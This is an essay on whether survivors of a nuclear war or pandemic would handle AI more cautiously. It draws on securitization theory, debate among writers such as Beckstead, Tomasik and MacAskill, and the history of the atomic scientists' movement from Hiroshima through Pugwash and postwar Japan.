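# Would the survivors of a global catastrophe be more cautious about AI?

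## What the question asks and why people disagree about it

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a significant share of the world's population or disrupts societies on an unprecedented scale, but does not necessarily cause human extinction. Nuclear war and severe pandemics are the standard examples. Most research on such events concerns prevention, death tolls and whether farming and industry would recover. A smaller body of writing covers what kind of society the survivors would run and how they would handle the dangerous technologies they still had. One of these is artificial intelligence (AI), which many researchers believe could also cause a catastrophe if people develop it carelessly.

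People disagree about whether survivors would be more cautious about AI. Some predict that disaster would make people careful. Officials who had lost a tenth of their country's population would see catastrophe as a real possibility, and they would listen and wait when an engineer warned that a new AI system might escape control. Others predict that disaster would bring emergency rule and haste. The remaining officials would govern by decree, distrust every neighbour that still had an army, and want any machine that might give them an advantage. Both predictions could be right about different people, or about the same official in different years.

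### Terms

The answer depends on the attitudes of the *surviving actors*, meaning the governments, armed forces, firms and scientists still able to build or direct AI after a catastrophe. Most survivors would not be among them. A farmer in Paraguay may draw wise conclusions from a nuclear war without affecting how anyone trains an AI system.

An actor is *safety-conscious* if it sees serious danger in AI and accepts delay or other sacrifices to reduce it. The danger may come from people misusing AI or from *misalignment*, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Whether an actor is safety-conscious depends on two separate attitudes. *Hazard perception* is how likely and how bad a person thinks a danger is, and *risk tolerance* is how much of that perceived danger the person accepts for a given gain.

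Suppose a minister must decide whether to let an AI system run the national power grid. Before the catastrophe, she puts the chance of a disastrous failure at 2 percent and would accept at most 1 percent for the benefit the system would bring, so she refuses. Afterwards, she puts the chance at 6 percent, having learned that disastrous failures happen. But two years of rationing medicine have accustomed her to choices in which every option kills someone, and she would now accept up to 10 percent for the same benefit, so she approves the system. She thinks AI is more dangerous than she did before, yet she acts less cautiously. Someone who asked her only whether AI frightened her would wrongly conclude that the catastrophe had made her more careful.

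A group's attitudes can also change because its membership changes, which is called a *selection effect*. If missiles kill a cabinet and spare the officers in a command bunker, the new government's views will be closer to the military's, even if no officer has changed his mind. Much of the pessimism about survivors concerns *security-state actors* (armed forces, intelligence services and the officials who direct them) and *emergency rule* (government under powers that suspend normal law, procedure or oversight during a crisis). The optimists rely mostly on the possibility of a *warning shot*, a survivable disaster that leads people to prepare for a worse one.

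### How a danger becomes a matter of security

The best-known account of how fear leads to emergency powers is the theory of *securitization*, developed by the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified and people set ordinary debate aside. The standard statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

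Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how an issue is securitized. Someone in authority, the securitizing actor, declares that something with a claim to survival, often the state, faces an existential threat. The thing under threat is called the referent object. This declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts it. The actor can then take measures that the normal rules would forbid. The size of a danger does not determine whether it is securitized. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, but governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify large-scale surveillance and war. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) had already stressed that an official who says "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against some development, and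 that power holders can use this claim to gain control of an issue.

After a nuclear war or a deadly pandemic, survivors would probably be easy to persuade that AI was a threat requiring exceptional measures. Which measures they chose would depend on what leaders said was in danger. If leaders presented AI as a threat to everyone left alive, the response would be to ban it or lock it down. If they presented a rival's AI as a threat to the nation, the response would be to build their own first. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, notes a similar limit in securitization theory, which explains why AI reached the security agenda but offers little insight into how different systems of government act on the threat.

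The national version of this framing is already familiar in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how major AI companies adopted it when the federal government asked for views on its AI Action Plan. The paper argues that the framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, which makes regulation very hard to defend. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that governments would get more durable and cooperative results by managing AI as a risk than by identifying it as a threat. Some critics of the Copenhagen School, however, want climate change securitized because they think nothing less would mobilise enough resources, and a person worried about AI could reason the same way.

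Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue in *WHO decides on the exception?* that when an issue such as a disease comes to be treated as a global threat, an international body, not just a state, can gain the authority to define the emergency and guide the response. A pandemic might therefore centralise some power across borders, which is harder to imagine after a nuclear war.

### The published arguments

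Four essays and the comments beneath two of them contain most of the explicit debate. Nick Beckstead's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, published by GiveWell in 2015, is addressed to people who think that only extinction matters much for the distant future, since humanity would recover from anything less. Beckstead, who worked for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, was less sure that it would recover, because the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, scholars disagree about what caused it, and no disaster since it began seems to have killed more than about 5 percent of the world's population. He also thought the risk of creating a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be much higher if the work fell to "less capable and thoughtful scientists in a violence-prone world" under an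 authoritarian regime.

Beckstead then listed possible benefits of a catastrophe. It might serve as a warning, or it might set industry back further than science and social progress, so that humanity would be more mature when it reached advanced AI. He answered the first point by saying that such lessons are too specific. People often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when arguing for biosecurity, but rarely as a warning about nuclear weapons. Hundreds of millions of deaths would be an extremely heavy loss to accept for better preparation against another danger of the same type. To the second point he replied that it is hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance, whereas the character of the people and institutions in charge matters whenever the technology arrives. He described his overall verdict as a considered judgement that he would find hard to justify formally.

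Whether people carry fear over from one danger to another is an empirical question, and the influenza example is weak evidence about it because it is a single case in which the second danger did not yet exist. Nobody had nuclear weapons in 1918, so nobody could have drawn a lesson about them while the memory of the pandemic was fresh. Survivors of a catastrophe today would already know about AI.

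Sören Mindermann objected in the comments on different grounds. He wrote that influenza was not a problem of global coordination, whereas other catastrophic risks seem likely to be. A disaster that happened because governments failed to coordinate "seems more likely to inoculate society against future coordination challenges." On this view, the survivors of a nuclear war might learn what happens when rivals cannot agree to stop, even if they learned nothing about software. Beckstead replied that he did not share the intuition. He thought coordination failures had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, and those wars seemed unlikely to have prepared anyone to coordinate on climate change.

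Climate change is an awkward example for Mindermann, though. States negotiate about it under a United Nations convention, and governments founded the United Nations because of the Second World War. Perhaps few people learned from the war to cooperate on anything except avoiding war, but it still left an organisation that later generations could use for other purposes. Climate negotiations have been slow, so this does not settle the matter, but it is a reason to consider institutions as well as attitudes.

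The two also differed about delay. Mindermann suggested that people and institutions might improve if a catastrophe postponed advanced AI, and that someone who expects the present generation to handle AI badly might see such a delay as the only route to a good outcome. Beckstead accepted that extra time could help, but he doubted that a catastrophe would slow technology more than social progress. He also expected civilisation on its present course to be reasonably well prepared, so a shock had more room to make things worse than better.

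Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main concern is reducing suffering, had reached a similar conclusion through a more political argument. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he started from the claim that catastrophes dislocate societies, which makes war more likely. War speeds up technology, makes governments willing to take risks to be first, and leaves them too hostile to cooperate. He expected governments to build or control artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's), because no military would ignore it. So, he argued, a catastrophe raises the chance that states race to build whatever crude AGI they can get to work. His evidence was that the American, Soviet, Indian, Pakistani and Israeli atomic bomb programmes all grew out of wars or armed rivalries.

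That record supports the claim that war leads to a reckless race, but it isn't evidence that a catastrophe leads to war. A nuclear catastrophe would already be a war, but a pandemic may not cause one. Colin Rust, another commenter on Beckstead's essay, observed that crises cluster, and that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. In his example the war came before the disease, so it doesn't show that a pandemic would lead to war.

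Tomasik also listed possible benefits of a catastrophe. People who have suffered may care more about the suffering of others. A poorer world might have more time to reflect on new technology, although fewer people would be free to do so. A common enemy can unite hostile groups, as in the 1954 Robbers Cave study, where two feuding groups of boys at a camp came together once they faced problems that neither could solve alone. A minority view holds that authoritarian governments would be better at enforcing safeguards. Tomasik framed the whole question as whether a catastrophe inoculates the world against further ones or starts a slippery slope towards them. The founding of the United Nations looks like an example of inoculation, and the path from the first world war to the second looks like a slippery slope, which he thought was generally the stronger pattern. In a July 2015 note, he became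 less hopeful that preventing catastrophes serves his own goal of reducing suffering, because some of them might cause complete extinction, but he did not withdraw the argument about war and racing there.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), expects the culture after a catastrophe to be "less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial, and less morally open-minded", though he does not argue for this at length. In a footnote in *Better Futures*, Forethought's collected edition of the series, he calls the effect of warning shots "real but also limited". He writes that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and is in some ways worse off, since pandemics have become a partisan subject and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. This goes further than Beckstead's objection, because here people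 failed to learn even about the danger that had just hurt them. But COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of humanity and left nearly every government in place, so it may be a poor guide to something a hundred times worse.

*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026), a forum essay written that September, argues that Beckstead and MacAskill are too confident that survivors would have worse values. Ruthless people might do best in the first months, by looting, but over several years cooperative communities would probably outlast them. Survivors would also remember much of the old morality, including that slavery is wrong. OscarD thinks democracies would come through a nuclear winter better than most countries, but he ends mainly uncertain. However, he agrees with MacAskill about warning shots. Their effect seems small, and it could go the other way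 if states became more suspicious and combative. The essay therefore supports optimism about survivors' caution towards AI less than its general argument suggests.

His opening scenario deserves more attention than he gives it. In it, a country that is losing the race to superintelligence starts a war out of fear, the war turns nuclear, and fewer than a billion people survive the winter that follows. Beckstead's objection about specificity is much weaker here, because AI rivalry caused the disaster and survivors would not have to generalise from bombs to software. They could still conclude either that nobody should ever race to build such systems again or that their country should never again fall behind.

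### What a judge has to fix first

These writers reach different verdicts partly because they have different cases in mind.

| Writer | Catastrophe | Whose attitudes matter | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead | Hundreds of millions dead, from any cause | Scientists and regimes that later build AI | The present course, which he thinks fairly good |
| Tomasik | Any disaster that makes war likelier | Governments and their militaries | Today's relatively peaceful politics |
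| MacAskill | Disasters that could kill billions | Global culture as a whole | Today's culture and level of democracy |
| OscarD | A nuclear winter that leaves under a billion people | Communities that rebuild industry | Today's values, which he thinks unusually good |

Catastrophes differ in size, cause and what they leave standing. A pandemic kills engineers but spares data centres, and there may be no one to blame for it. Nuclear war destroys both people and equipment, and leaves survivors with an enemy. Most estimates rate extinction as less likely than a catastrophe with survivors. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik reproduces, the median respondent gave nuclear war a 10 percent chance of killing more than a billion people and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The case worth judging is a nuclear war or pandemic that kills hundreds of millions or more and leaves at least a few actors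 with chips, electricity and people who know how to use them.

Victims, victors, makers of the technology and bystanders have reasons to draw different lessons from a catastrophe. A government that lost its cities may want guarantees above all. One that believes it won may conclude that boldness worked. The makers can feel responsible in a way that nobody else does, and some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb later campaigned to control it. A neutral country that lost only its trade may see the catastrophe most clearly but have the least influence.

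The answer also depends on how long recovery takes. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* (Aldred, 2022) splits recovery into two probabilities, that technology recovers after a collapse and that good political systems and values recover if technology does. This split suits a collapse that lasts for generations. If a few data centres and their staff survive, the first probability is close to one from the start, and values have little time to improve before someone uses AI. Commenting on OscarD's essay in April 2026, Denkenberger warned that temporarily worse values could shape AGI, which could then make them permanent. The first decade or two therefore matters most, while people who lived through the disaster still hold office.

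The baseline is the easiest choice to overlook. One can compare survivors with themselves before the catastrophe, or with the people who would have been running AI at the same date if the catastrophe had never happened. The second comparison is the right one for judging the catastrophe's effect, because attitudes to AI would have changed anyway. It also explains much of the disagreement between Beckstead and Mindermann. People who think the world would handle AI well without a catastrophe see more to lose from one than people who think it would handle AI badly.

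The problem breaks into five questions that need to be answered in order, because a bad answer to a later one can cancel a good answer to an earlier one. What do people learn from the disaster about danger in general and how much of it to accept? Do those lessons apply to AI, or only to bombs and viruses? Who rules afterwards, given that those who learned the most may be dead or out of office? What do the rulers' institutions reward? A frightened officer may still field a system if his or her career depends on it. What do rivals force the rulers to do? A careful government may decide that it cannot wait if it believes its enemy is about to deploy a dangerous system.

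## What the atomic scientists won and lost after Hiroshima

The scientists who built the atomic bomb are the closest historical test of whether disaster makes people careful. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, and by the end of the year the two bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Within three months of the bombings, scientists who had built the weapon were in Washington lobbying for limits on it. People who expect the survivors of a catastrophe to handle AI carefully can cite this example, but its weight depends on whether the bombing caused the scientists' caution and whether that caution changed what governments did.

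### Doubts before the bomb fell

Many of the scientists were worried before the bomb was dropped. The University of Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had finished most of its work by early 1945, so its staff had time to think about what would come next. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts. Seven Chicago scientists answered ten days later with a secret memorandum.

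In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep its nuclear lead. Physicists elsewhere already understood the basic science, and a country as large as the Soviet Union would surely find uranium. A bigger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They thought a country that had used the bomb without warning would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the bomb abolished. They warned that without an international agreement the arms race would start in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb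 on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

Four senior physicists on an official panel rejected the proposal. They were Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was being developed. They wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). In July, Szilard tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), in which he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", perhaps to retaliate against them.

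The signers were not typical even of the Chicago laboratory. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported how 150 of the laboratory's staff voted that July. Fifteen percent wanted the army to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, preferred a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use. Another 26 percent wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Only 13 percent chose an option that ruled out military use in the war. Most of these scientists wanted to warn Japan first and would have accepted an attack if the warning failed.

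Doubt was even rarer at Los Alamos, where physicists who had earlier calculated whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere were now racing to assemble one. According to the CERN Courier, few people there asked whether they should carry on, even though Germany was close to defeat and Japan lacked the means to make a bomb. One exception was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who left the project in late 1944.

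The scientists' caution predated the bombing. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a thesis on the movement, concludes that the bombing turned worries a few people had held in private into ones that many announced in public. Several leaders of the public campaign, including Szilard, had been worried beforehand. If AI followed the same pattern, a catastrophe would give already worried researchers more colleagues and a much larger audience, but would be less likely to produce caution where there had been none.

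### The fight for civilian control

For two months after the bombings the scientists stayed quiet, because the War Department had asked them to. On 3 October 1945 the department's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which proposed a part-time commission and two powerful full-time administrators, who could be military officers. A breach of security could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and passing on secrets with intent to harm the country could bring thirty years. The House committee allowed one day of hearings, at which every witness favoured the bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it in a telegram.

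The younger scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site in Tennessee, were furious. One visitor from Los Alamos wrote home that their leaders, "these worthy men", must have been duped. Drueding attributes the split to wartime conditions at each laboratory. The army had forbidden people at Chicago and Oak Ridge to discuss their work with one another, and they came to distrust military control. Oppenheimer had insisted that cleared scientists at Los Alamos could talk freely, and they were readier to believe him when he said the bill was adequate. The campaign was driven partly by a professional interest in free research, so a forecaster should not count all of it as fear of the weapon.

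Groups from the main laboratories joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older. The Federation had a small office and one secretary, but it found allies quickly. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, among those who backed civilian control. Opponents of the bill won a second day of hearings and sent Congress a large number of letters. Truman withdrew his support, and by December the bill had no chance in the Senate. The Federation kept growing for a while after this victory and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*.

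Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. It provided for a full-time civilian commission, mild secrecy rules and a clause giving any future international agreement priority over American law. *The McMahon Bill* records that General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's commander, objected to nearly all of it, including the plan to keep finished weapons in civilian custody. The bill looked safe until 16 February 1946, when news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring interested in the bomb. Almost overnight, letters to Congress supporting McMahon dwindled to a few.

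The scientists spent the next five months limiting the damage. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could look into anything the commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, persuaded General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, to support something weaker. Vandenberg agreed to confine the board to military applications. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79 after attaching 71 amendments, and a joint House-Senate committee then dropped most of the important ones. Truman signed it on 1 August.

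The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control of the country's atomic program from the army to a new Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it. But the armed forces kept some influence. A serving or retired officer had to head the commission's weapons division. A Military Liaison Committee had the right to see everything relating to weapons and could take its objections through the service secretaries to the president. The first section of the law also made every peaceful aim subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

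The law's secrecy rules were harsher than those in the May-Johnson bill, which the scientists had defeated. All information about making weapons or fissionable material was secret unless the commission released it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face execution, while the maximum penalty in the May-Johnson bill had been thirty years in prison. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to report on people's "character, associations, and loyalty" before they could see secret data or, in normal circumstances, join the commission's staff. The law also banned exchanges of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards existed. In practice this shut out even the British, who had been partners in the wartime project, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly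 decided to build their own bomb.

The military regained some control over the following years. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that from Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon, although only the president could authorise their use. The commissioners also proved more deferential than their supporters had hoped. Louis Ridenour, a physicist, had campaigned for the McMahon bill, which created the commission. In the spring of 1948, eighteen months after the commission began work, he wrote angrily to its chairman. The Department of Energy's *Research* quotes the letter, in which he accused the commission of avoiding anything that conservative congressmen or the armed forces might dislike. He was mainly angry about research money, so his letter is only indirect evidence about weapons policy.

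### The failure of international control

The scientists wanted an international system to keep every country from building bombs even more than they wanted civilian control, and for a few weeks in the spring of 1946 they thought they might get it. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its physicist, drafted a plan for Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could be used to make bombs, and would run them for peaceful purposes. The plan relied on ownership more than inspection, on the theory that a national government could not secretly divert material from a plant it did not operate. The consultants accepted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the plan would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, which they regarded as inevitable. William Higinbotham, a leader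 of the Federation, recalled that its members took the plan up like a new bible and went out to ring doorbells.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it but added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the United Nations Security Council could veto. He presented it on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the weapons before discussing how to enforce the ban. On 1 July the United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

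The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported a historic agreement with the veto as the only major point of difference. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as defunct within weeks, although token debate continued into 1948.

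Movement scientists blamed Baruch, and Drueding largely agrees, arguing that he turned a welcoming offer into a hostile one. His demands can't have helped. But the Department of Energy historians report that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The Soviet bomb project was already running at full speed. The Americans never considered changing the main features of their proposal, because they saw the bomb as their answer to the Soviet army in Europe.

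Both sides could defend their proposals as cautious, but they disagreed about which side had to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to outsiders while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. A gentler negotiator would have faced the same problem. In September, a scientific subcommittee with Soviet members had agreed unanimously that there was no technical obstacle to effective control, but this did not resolve the dispute.

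The scientists could influence Congress through hearings, letters and friendly senators. They had no comparable way to influence the Soviet government, and once the talks moved to the United Nations, they had little influence even on the American negotiator.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led American officials to consider a far larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, a panel chaired by Oppenheimer that included Fermi and James Conant. All three had trusted the government in 1945, when the younger scientists had not, but by late 1949 they were among the strongest opponents of the hydrogen bomb.

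No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", although they expected a determined effort to have a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to make a bomb that "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in the pledge, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect any test by a country that broke it. The majority accepted that the Soviet Union might build the Super anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter it from trying, and that the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets used the weapon.

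The same report recommended studying ways to make more fissionable material, whatever the cost, and stepping up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. So one of the most famous acts of restraint in the arms race came from people who were also proposing to expand the arsenal. They thought one weapon was too dangerous to build, and they could say so partly because their country had plenty of others.

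The commissioners disagreed, and they told Truman in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". Truman passed it to a committee of three: Acheson, by then secretary of state, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal, who chaired the commission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for the weapon. On the committee, only Lilienthal had serious doubts. When the three met the president on 31 January 1950, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build it. They said yes, and he approved the programme after about seven minutes.

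By 1950 McMahon had changed too. He chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the commission under his own law, and he lobbied Truman hard for the hydrogen bomb. He still feared nuclear war, but his fear that the Soviet Union would get the weapon first led him to support building it. The chemist Harold Urey, one of the movement's best-known members, had begun to shift in a similar way. By the late 1940s he was considering a union of countries for "self-defense against totalitarianism" instead of atomic controls agreed with Moscow.

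The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later defended the losing side in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judging the committee's advice basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The two views are compatible, because the majority had never claimed that Moscow would reciprocate, only that the United States would be safe enough if it didn't. But the majority was asking a president to accept a visible disadvantage, five months after his country had lost its atomic monopoly, in return for a benefit to humanity that nobody could measure, and it is hard to think of a democratic leader who would have agreed.

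### The security system turns on the scientists

By then the movement had almost collapsed. The Federation owed $10,000 by September 1946, after spending only about $23,000 in the first eight months of that year. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a fundraising body chaired by Albert Einstein, had raised nearly $100,000 with its first appeal, but it stopped asking for money in June 1948 because its members could no longer agree on what to ask for. A few chapters kept trying. In November 1949 the Federation of American Scientists' Brookhaven members argued in the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) that the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals were still sound and that American negotiators were wrong to present their own proposals as take-it-or-leave-it.

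Fear of communism did more lasting harm than debt. In the summer of 1946 the movement's main educational body dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. FBI files indicate that its leaders were trying to remove possible communist influence, though they denied it. From 1947 scientists with left-wing connections found it harder to get the clearances their jobs required. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Edward Condon, who had advised the Senate on the McMahon bill, of associating with spies. It never proved anything, but the suspicion followed him for the rest of his career. Drueding finds that by 1949 members were declining to comment on science policy, which they had claimed a duty to speak about four years earlier, because it was "outside their field of competence".

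The best-known case was Oppenheimer's. In November 1953 William Borden, who had run the staff of McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secret information, and a three-member board held hearings in April and May 1954. Much of the questioning concerned his old communist associations and the lies he had told security officers during the war. But the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, also questioned him closely about the 1949 advice. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which Robb read out the statement that a super bomb should never be produced. Robb asked whether this meant opposing only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer conceded that it meant opposing the programme altogether.

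The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the decision four to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The commission's chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had argued for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The scientists had won this civilian commission in 1946, and its security procedures rested on the loyalty clause they had accepted as part of the bargain.

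Civilian control of a dangerous technology is therefore weak evidence that it will be handled cautiously. Nearly all the men who made the main decisions after 1949 were civilians, including Truman, Johnson, McMahon and Strauss. As the Copenhagen School would predict, they had come to see the bomb as a matter of national survival, on which a dissenting expert could look like a threat. The Oppenheimer case also had a selection effect, because it removed a cautious adviser, and it served as a warning to the others.

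### Fallout, Pugwash and the test ban

Caution began to return that same spring because of an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one lithium isotope in the fuel would behave. Radioactive ash fell on people living in the Marshall Islands and on the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died in September.

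The Bravo test killed far fewer people than the Hiroshima bomb, but it did more to change opinion about testing. The bombs dropped on Japanese cities had threatened other people in a war that was already over, whereas fallout could land on anyone in peacetime because their own government or an ally had chosen to test a weapon. The world's leading experts had also underestimated Bravo's yield by a factor of more than two.

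On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement in London that Einstein had signed days before his death. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Its eleven signatories included Rotblat, the chemist Linus Pauling, the communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Hideki Yukawa, Japan's first Nobel laureate. Russell had wanted names from both sides of the Cold War so that neither side could dismiss the manifesto as propaganda.

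The meeting took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton lent his summer home and paid the costs. Twenty-two people from ten countries attended, including Szilard, twelve years after his petition. Seven were American, three Soviet, three Japanese, two British and two Canadian, and one each came from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland.

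Participants in the Pugwash conferences came as private individuals and met behind closed doors, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments. Many had access to officials at home and passed on what they heard. The Soviet members needed official approval to travel, so they were never quite private individuals, but their official ties gave a proposal that interested them some chance of reaching the leadership. Some American participants gained access to their own leaders after attending. Jerome Wiesner, for example, became John F. Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks after the Moscow meeting of 1960.

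The conferences' influence is easiest to trace in the negotiations over nuclear testing. The Americans, Soviets and British stopped testing in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons the next month. At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors that could monitor underground tests without foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December. He also offered to allow two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground.

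There are strong reasons to doubt that the scientists did much to bring about the treaty. Their particular contribution concerned underground tests, which the treaty didn't cover. Leaders also had their own reasons to sign, including public anger about fallout, worry about a Chinese bomb, and the fright the Cuban missile crisis had given Kennedy and Khrushchev. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to mass protest, which elite conferences did little to organise. A staff study published by a United States Senate subcommittee in 1961 even portrayed Pugwash as a tool of Soviet propaganda. The treaty cut fallout sharply but didn't slow the arms race much. Most of the nuclear tests in history took place underground after 1963.

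The evidence that Pugwash made a difference is stronger for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In the mid-1960s many Soviet officials thought such defences were good because they only protected people. At Pugwash and related meetings, American scientists argued that defences would provoke each side into building more missiles to overwhelm them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied the Soviet side, concludes that these contacts helped to change minds in Moscow. Cost and the prospect of an American defence system also gave Soviet leaders reasons to accept limits, so one can't say how much the conversations mattered. But the scientists did spread a new idea to people with power, which they had not managed to do in 1946.

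Even on a generous view, this recovery was slow. Castle Bravo came nine years after Hiroshima, and the test ban came eighteen years after it. Survivors with working data centres might make their most important choices about AI much sooner than that after a catastrophe.

### The countries that had suffered

American scientists are an odd stand-in for survivors. Their side had won the war, their cities were intact, and they felt responsible for a disaster that other people had suffered. Countries that had been through something closer to a catastrophe behaved in two quite different ways.

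Japan fits the prediction of caution better than the United States does. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, pledged never to take part in research for war. It repeated the pledge in 1967, after learning that the American army had been paying for Japanese research, and again in 2017, when the defence ministry was offering universities money. Occupation censors had restricted writing about the bombings, and many survivors hid their history because employers and prospective in-laws shunned them. A mass movement began only in 1954, in response to the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. A petition against hydrogen bombs, started by local groups that included housewives in Tokyo, gathered over 30 million signatures by August 1955, about one for every three people in Japan. Survivors of the bombings founded a national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, in 1956,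 and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

However, Japan's fear of nuclear weapons did not extend to nuclear power. On 4 March 1954, three days after the Bravo test and before news of it broke, the lower house of parliament approved the country's first budget for reactor research, 235 million yen. The Science Council responded by demanding that nuclear research be open, democratic and independent, and parliament wrote those principles into a 1955 law that limited the research to peaceful purposes. Yukawa joined Japan's new atomic energy commission but left after about a year, reportedly because he thought it was rushing to import reactors. Some bomb survivors supported nuclear power as a way to bring some good out of what had happened to them, and many people saw the promise of civilian power almost as compensation for the bomb. By 2011, when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant, Japan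 had 54 reactors.

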